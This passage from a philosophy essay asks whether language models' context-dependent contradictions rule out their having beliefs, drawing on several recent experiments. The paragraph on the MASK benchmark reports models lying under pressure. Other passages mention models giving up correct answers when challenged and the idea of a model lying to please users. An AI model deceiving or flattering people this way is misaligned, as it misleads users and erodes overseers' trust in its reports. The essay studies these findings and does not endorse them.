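A model may answer a question reliably and still change its answer when something else enters the context window. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that one version of the model Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 tries. They then showed it a conversation in which invented AI systems agreed on the same plausible wrong answer, and its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. For example, it had always correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after the invented systems named him.

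The original answers never varied, so chance can't explain such a large change. But changing an answer after new testimony is not necessarily a contradiction. A person who hears several others agree on a name may reasonably decide that she was wrong. The main difference is that the model will answer "Viana" again in the next conversation, where it has no record of its peers' answers.

In another version of the test, the peers didn't mention the question and only discussed true facts about the wrong person, as if a question about Newton followed a conversation about Leibniz. Accuracy still fell, which is harder to excuse because these facts give no reason to change the answer. Here the conversation works much like a context cue in the human experiments.

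The main experiments used four models and usually produced smaller drops in accuracy than the pilot. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model could answer related questions, about eight for each fact. On facts that Qwen3 had always recalled correctly, interference from peers reduced its accuracy to 82 percent for roughly the third whose related questions it answered best, and to 71 percent for roughly the third whose related questions it answered worst. In the tests with several peers, one peer that gave the right answer clearly reduced the interference, as a single dissenter reduces conformity in classic experiments on people.

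### A secret choice that keeps changing

In Luo, Xu and colleagues' *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model secretly picked one of ten numbers or things and answered yes-or-no questions while another model tried to guess its pick. After each answer, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy what it had picked, so the question never appeared in the original game.

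| Model | Turns on which the reported number changed | Turns on which the reported thing changed | Number games with an open contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% |

In nearly every game, the model's report changed at least once. The temperature was zero for the results in this table, so random word choice didn't cause the changes. An answer can follow mechanically from the conversation and still look haphazard to an observer who doesn't know in advance which question will change it.

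These models may never have picked a number. Suppose the ten numbers include 34 and 58, and the model has said that its number is even. In the copy, it reports 34. After it has also said that the number is above 20, it reports 58. Both numbers fit all the answers the guesser has heard. A person would remember having picked 34, but the model's context window contains only the questions and answers, which don't favor 34 over 58. When Luo and colleagues put the chosen target in the context window, the problem went away. The changing reports are therefore better evidence that the model never chose a number than that it has contradictory beliefs about which number it chose.

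Keeping a model's report steady also didn't make its public answers consistent. Before further training, a smaller Qwen model openly contradicted itself in every number game and changed its report on 37 percent of turns. Training it to stay close to its first report reduced this to 14 percent, but it still contradicted itself in every game.

### Forecasts that disagree with bets

Juliet's opinions about race conflict with how she treats students. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, looked for a similar gap between models' answers and their actions. They asked seven models to forecast the answers to 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then told them the site's odds and asked them to bet. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The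 market probability was 45.4 percent, so a model that had forecast 30 percent should have bet on "no".

The models bet on the side that matched their forecasts at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Most of the models chose the right side in a practice bet on a fair coin. Their bets also stayed fairly consistent when Pal and colleagues changed how the models should value their winnings, with each model's choices correlating at about 0.85 to 0.9 with its earlier ones.

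The market's odds gave the models new information, but a sensible response to it wouldn't produce this result. A model that moved from 30 percent partway toward 45.4 percent should still bet on "no". A simpler explanation is that something in the betting prompt biased the models toward one side. The prompt that Pal and colleagues print contains one worked example, a bet on "yes". A model that tended to copy it would bet consistently, but often against its forecasts. Changing the example to a bet on "no" would show whether this happened. The newer models that Smolin and Wilder tested handled bets much more consistently, but they faced different questions and saw no market odds.

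A model's statement can also conflict with its belief because the model has another aim. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked models neutral questions several times to establish what they believed, then pressured them to say something else, for example in a press statement. Among ten of the models, the statement contradicted the neutral answers in between 27 percent of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 percent (Grok 2). Ren and colleagues count these cases as lies rather than contradictory beliefs, and models questioned afterward reported having lied. The confused witness would likewise contradict her own belief if she decided to protect the perpetrator.

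Ren and colleagues recorded the model as having "no belief" when its answers to the neutral questions disagreed with one another. That is a cautious rule for a study of lying, but it assumes the unified picture and would also imply that the confused witness had no belief about the beard.

### A fact learned in one direction and an impossible city

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often failed to work out that B is A. A model that could name an actor's mother might be unable to name the same woman's son. This closely resembles the case of Jack, who knows which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in but can't say who lives in 23-H. The models failed on facts learned in training, but could usually reverse "A is B" if it was in the context window. *DeFrame* (2026) still lists the problem among the known weaknesses of language models,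 along with misreading negations and letting irrelevant material affect an answer.

Like Jack's, this failure is a lack of access, not a contradiction. When asked who the woman's son is, the model doesn't deny that she is the actor's mother. It would contradict itself only if it confidently named someone else.

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. It became very good at giving valid routes, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets that don't exist and connections that no real city could have. Its directions also became much less reliable when they forced it to take detours. As with the people who learned the wormhole maze, success on practiced routes had hidden the lack of a coherent layout. The detours were a better test because a driver who has learned only which turn usually comes next,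 and not how the streets fit together, may be unable to find another way.

### Showing a model its own contradiction

Sommer and Lombrozo showed people their inconsistent answers about whales and asked whether they wanted to change any. Researchers have given models several similar chances to correct themselves. Xu and colleagues had models answer questions after hearing from invented peers, then asked them to reconsider their answers. This table shows the results for roughly the third of facts where each model's related knowledge was worst.

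| Model | Accuracy after interference | Accuracy after reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 74% | 77% |
| Qwen3 | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 77% | 85% |
| OLMo2 | 71% | 82% |

All four models improved, so the right answer was often still available to them. But they were shown only their latest answer, not the two that conflicted. Asking a model to reconsider can also lead it to abandon correct answers. When Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up 73 percent of its incorrect answers but also 39 percent of its correct ones.

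*Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) is closer to the whale study. Chatbots that had answered a question differently in different languages had a chance to treat the difference as a mistake. For the plainest kind of inconsistency, none of them simply stood by its answers, but ChatGPT and Claude were still inconsistent after correcting themselves. The original answers may not have needed correcting, since a word and its usual translation can differ in meaning. As with the question about ducks, two answers may look contradictory only because they respond to slightly different questions.

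Other methods help the model find the conflict. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), a separate logic program checks a model's latest answer against its earlier ones. If they can't all be true, the model receives the conflicting claims and proposes a revision, which may change or weaken the latest answer or withdraw an earlier one. The program accepts the revision only if it removes the contradiction. This can make the final answers consistent, but it gives the model much more help than Lewis needed when he thought about the street and the railroad together.

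Models have also edited contradictions out of their own writing. Revision removed the contradictory information in all but one of the longer examples in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023). Sometimes the method just deleted a sentence, which makes a text consistent without establishing which claim was true.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports the same difficulty with simple questions about time and space. Some models answered "before" more often than "after", which could lead a model to place each of two events before the other, depending on which the question mentioned first. The paper offers ways to make such answers consistent, but no effective way to make them both consistent and true. Changing either answer removes the contradiction, even if the changed answer was the correct one.

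## Whether the fragmentation defence extends to language models

A language model that gives opposite answers in two conversations may believe neither. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe sceptics who cite such contradictions as evidence that models merely repeat patterns in text. They reject the sceptics' general argument, but they think that how models react to small changes in a prompt may be the most serious challenge to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

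Divided people suggest a reply, which we can call the *parity argument*.

1. People contradict themselves depending on the context.
2. Those people still have beliefs.
3. So contradicting itself depending on the context doesn't by itself show that a system has no beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder make a similar comparison when they introduce their experiments. Critics have objected that models respond to the framing of a problem, act against their stated beliefs and break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder point out that people do all of this too.

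The parity argument seems sound, but it only removes an objection and gives us no reason to think that a model has beliefs. A dictionary with two contradictory entries has no beliefs, and correcting one entry wouldn't give it any. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) notes that we can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

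Lewis had countless consistent beliefs, and we had every reason to count him as a believer before he mentioned Nassau Street. With a language model, we are still trying to find out whether it is a believer at all. Anyone defending models therefore has to check whether the models themselves meet the conditions of the fragmentation defence.

### Checking the conditions

The defence assumes interpretationism. Smolin and Wilder quote a version of this view from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). In this version, the beliefs and desires we attribute to a system need only predict its actions "sufficiently well", and people can disagree about how well is sufficient.

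The strongest models do well on coherence within a task. In a harder version of their test, Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to two of the three kinds of decision in two subjects, then used it to predict the remaining kind in a new subject. The predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the strongest models' answers, but much less for weaker models. This is a good test because changing the stakes is like changing what the confused witness wants.

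Predicting which answer a context will select is harder. An experimenter who adds invented peers to a conversation knows which wrong answer to expect, because he knows what he has added. But when a model secretly "picked" a number, nobody could have predicted which question would change its report.

Language models sometimes correct their contradictions, but they also abandon correct answers when someone challenges them, so a revision may show only that the model yields to challenges.

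The remaining condition is that the parts share most of their information, including what the system has just learned. Two conversations with one model share everything from training. But if a user mentions in one that the parking lot is flooded, the other continues without that information, as Bo's afternoon shift did at the clinic. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, within a session, agents built from models can break a programming task into steps, run tests and change their plan when a test fails. What they learn at one step therefore guides the next.

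| Condition | Within one conversation | Between conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Each part is coherent | largely, for the strongest models when the prompt supplies the facts | the same, taking each conversation separately |
| An observer knows what selects the part | sometimes | sometimes |
| The parts share background knowledge | yes | yes, from training |
| The parts share new information | yes, while it is in the context window | no, unless someone copies it across |

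The defence therefore works better for contradictions within one conversation than for contradictions between conversations, which are the kind sceptics usually cite.

### What a belief inside a model would have to do

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that we can find stable beliefs in models from behavior alone. We can pay a person for accurate forecasts, for example, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking there for a way in which the model marks claims as true or false. They set four requirements for counting it as a belief.

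The marks must be accurate on subjects where we expect the model to be right. They must be coherent, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup". They must be uniform, so that researchers can read them in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers. The model must also use them. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper for someone going out in the rain. If researchers change its internal mark for "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the mark.

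All four requirements can be met to different degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein say that people aren't perfectly coherent either, only coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful, which is close to the parity argument. But one of their reasons for requiring coherence is that it lets us understand a model as seeing the world in roughly one way. If a model gave very different answers to two versions of the same question, they ask what it would really believe. We can ask the same about the confused witness and the beard. A fragmentation theorist would answer by requiring coherence within each fragment and recording when each one is in use.

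A model could represent truth uniformly, in the same way in every conversation, and still represent a claim as true in one conversation and false in another. It could also represent truth in different ways without contradicting itself. In work by Marks and Tegmark, the representation of truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity, and allow that a model with a piecemeal way of tracking truth would still have beliefs in some sense. The finding concerns how a model stores its view of cities, so it doesn't show that the model has two conflicting views of them.

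### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether coherence is a standard that applies to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she is subject to this standard and falls short of it, whereas a toaster isn't irrational because the standard doesn't apply to it.

Developers first train a language model only to predict text, a stage called pre-training. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with no further training generally has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. They reason that falsehood alone makes a belief defective. If I believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant and I'm not, something is wrong with my belief, but nothing is wrong with *imagining* that I am. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state that misrepresents the world isn't defective if it helps predict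 the text.

They reach a similar conclusion about coherence. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, so their beliefs should contain none. A pre-trained model, however, learns from text full of contradictions, so the better it learns, the more of them it should reproduce.

Developers usually train a model further, for instance by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for truthful ones. Hofweber and colleagues think this can give the model's internal states the new aim of being true. Contradictory states can't all be true, so the standard of coherence would then apply to the model as it does to us. They admit that raters can reward only what they *think* is true, and that it isn't clear exactly what it takes for a state to aim at truth.

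Herrmann and Levinstein give less weight to what a system was trained for. Evolution selected people for having offspring, and people came to track the truth as a by-product. A model might also come to track the truth, because doing so helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this and still say that we shouldn't judge the model's states by whether they track the truth. But they would then have to explain why evolution made truth the standard for human beliefs when text prediction can't make it the standard for a model's states.

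If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a pre-trained model doesn't need the fragmentation defence, because its contradictions aren't lapses and it has no beliefs to defend. A model with further training could need it, but its contradictions are hard to interpret because they may be either failures of rationality or faithful copies of contradictory text. To tell these apart, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models on text whose contradictions they can measure. They report that one such model's probabilities followed the amount of contradiction in its training text, and they take this largely as a sign that rational standards have some effect. We would also expect this result from a model that simply learned its text well.

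The arguments of Herrmann and Levinstein and of Hofweber and colleagues challenge the defence, though neither group discusses fragmentation by name. This is because a system might meet an interpretationist's criteria for belief even if none of its internal states are used as beliefs or aim at the truth.

### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

A more serious difference between models and divided people is that a model learns from many people at once. Andreas (2022) illustrates this in *Language Models as Agent Models* with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of claims, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author.

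Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten claims each and trained a small neural network to predict them. When the network produced its own articles, 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent fitted a B author, and 36 percent fitted only an author who believed everything. The training articles were not labelled by author type, but Andreas could still identify the type with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A-type text 89 percent of the time.

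A simplified calculation shows how an article's opening can narrow down what follows. Suppose A and B contain the same number of claims and share none, and each author picks at random from the claims he believes, with repeats allowed.

| Article so far | Chance of an A author | Chance of an author who believes everything | Chance that the next claim is from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 33% | 50% |
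| One claim from A | 67% | 33% | 83% |
| Three claims from A | 89% | 11% | 94% |
| Five claims from A | 97% | 3% | 98% |

We could write a very good access table for a network that had learned these chances, because an observer can read the opening to learn the condition in advance, and what follows an A opening is nearly always consistent. But it would be odd to say that the network believes A in one situation and B in another, as Lewis believed two things about Nassau Street. Andreas thinks that when a model's training text comes from people with incompatible beliefs, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to believe anything, and that the only beliefs are those of the authors it imitates.

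The same point applies to fiction. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example on its Alignment Science Blog in which a pre-trained model continues a story about Linda, who wants David to recommend her for a job. The model adds that David secretly wants the job himself and that Linda doesn't know this. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what each character believes. Linda's and David's beliefs differ, but nobody would say that the model had contradicted itself.

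Lewis changed his mind when he considered his conflicting beliefs together. But the network learned to imitate authors who assert both sides of a contradiction, and it asserted both sides in about a third of its articles.

However, learning from people who disagree can't by itself rule out belief, since everyone does it. A child may hear from one teacher that all mammals have hair and from another that whales have none. Belief depends on whether the learner treats the two claims as being about one world, so that accepting one counts against the other. Training a model to answer truthfully may encourage it to treat claims this way, while training it only to continue text doesn't require it to.

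Andreas's conclusion also seems too strong for claims that all the authors accept. If both A and B include "cats are mammals", no author disagrees about cats, and the mixture of authors gives us no reason to deny that the network believes it. (Their agreement doesn't show that the network does believe it either.)

Some contradictions in a language model's output can't be explained by the model imitating many authors or by it having fragmented beliefs. Andreas quotes a passage from a version of GPT-3 in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also remembers that she always made it for them. The context doesn't change between the two claims, and no sensible author would have believed both.

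### Which thing would be the believer?

If one model can imitate many believers, we have to say which entity's beliefs the defence is meant to cover. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". He uses the prefix to discuss states that explain behaviour as beliefs do, without settling whether they are real beliefs. He thinks a quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware it runs on.

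Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend a similar view, on which the best candidate for the mind may be a virtual instance, roughly one run of the model through a conversation. They argue that the model keeps drawing on its earlier processing as it writes, which connects the moments of a conversation somewhat as memory connects the moments of a person's life. They also take seriously two views on which the mind is a *persona*, a character such as a helpful assistant, either as it exists in a single instance or as it belongs to the model more generally.

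The choice determines whether there is a contradiction. One example is the model that always answered "Viana" until invented peers said "Palis".

| Candidate for the believer | What the two answers would be | Does it need the fragmentation defence? |
|---|---|---|
| The model in all its conversations | one believer's conflicting answers | yes |
| One conversation | two believers' answers | no |
| A persona in one conversation | two believers' answers | no |
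| A persona shared by many conversations | one believer's conflicting answers, if the persona is the same | yes |

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the view that each session produces a separate agent. On this view, a model that writes poetry for you on Monday and plays chess against you on Tuesday would be two agents, and the one playing chess would have no interest in poetry. It would be absurd to defend Lewis by saying that one man walked along Nassau Street and another took the train, because Lewis on the train remembers the street and has the same plans for the evening. Two conversations usually have no such connection, so it is more reasonable to count two believers for models than for Lewis.

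But the view makes it hard to explain why so many conversations agree. If a model names Paris as the capital of France in a million conversations, the obvious explanation is what it learned in training, which is common to all of them. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's answers from one line of reasoning helped predict its decisions after a different line, though less well than answers from the same line did. This suggests an intermediate position. It may be best to attribute to the model the beliefs it reliably expresses in every conversation, and to a single conversation the beliefs that depend on its text.

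A persona that lasts through many conversations also has some appeal as the believer. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) describes users who become convinced that they have "awakened" a lasting character with a name such as Aura or Nova. Their conviction shows how naturally people look for a believer that outlasts a single conversation but isn't the whole model, though it isn't evidence that Aura has beliefs.

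Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it is lying. It would then have a single set of beliefs, and we wouldn't need fragments to explain its answers. This could be true in some cases, but it doesn't explain why models also made mistakes when the invented peers had given no answer that a model could repeat to please them.

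### An access table for any text generator

Norby's worry that fragments only restate behavior is especially pressing for language models, because so many prompts can serve as conditions. A vocabulary of only a thousand words allows 10³⁰ ten-word prompts. An access table with one row for each prompt would perfectly fit even a program that chose its answers by counting the letters in the prompt.

We could even fill in the rows with degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim by asking whether the claim is true and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies:

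credence = probability of agreeing ÷ (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing).

If a model has a 60 percent chance of agreeing, a 20 percent chance of disagreeing and a 20 percent chance of avoiding the question, its credence is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75 percent. This formula gives a number for any program that assigns probabilities to replies, including pre-trained models, which Hofweber and colleagues think generally have no beliefs. A different conversation before the question may change the number, which would add another row to the table.

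A single row doesn't avoid the problem if we can interpret it however we like. Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number can encode any behavior if the rule for reading it is flexible enough. For example, we could write a model's sixteen yes-or-no answers as a string of ones and zeros, put "0." in front, and call the result its degree of belief. That number would match all sixteen answers but wouldn't predict any others.

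Smolin and Wilder's formula rules this out because "yes" must become more likely as the degree of belief rises. Someone who defends fragmented belief in models needs limits too, and she can use the same ones as for people. She would name a few conditions before seeing any answers, then check that each row still guides the model when its task changes. These tests are easier to run on models than on people because an experimenter can start again with a copy that has no memory of the previous question.

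A sceptic can reply that Andreas's network would pass part of this test, since the opening of an article predicts its later claims, yet the network still has no beliefs. The defender can answer that the network only continues lists and never uses a claim to do anything else. The strongest models, by contrast, change their decisions sensibly when the stakes change. But the stakes come from the prompt, and Goldstein and Levinstein worry that an agent whose goals all come from a user's instructions has desires only in a derivative sense. The defender may say that the witness also goes to the lineup because the police ask her to. The sceptic will answer that she has her own reasons for helping them or refusing.

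Looking inside a model could settle part of this dispute. Suppose researchers find the internal state that seems to mark a claim as true in one kind of conversation, and they reverse it. If this changes what the model says, bets and plans in that kind of conversation, the table's row for it describes something the model uses for several purposes. If they have to find and reverse a different state for every prompt, the table only lists prompts and answers.
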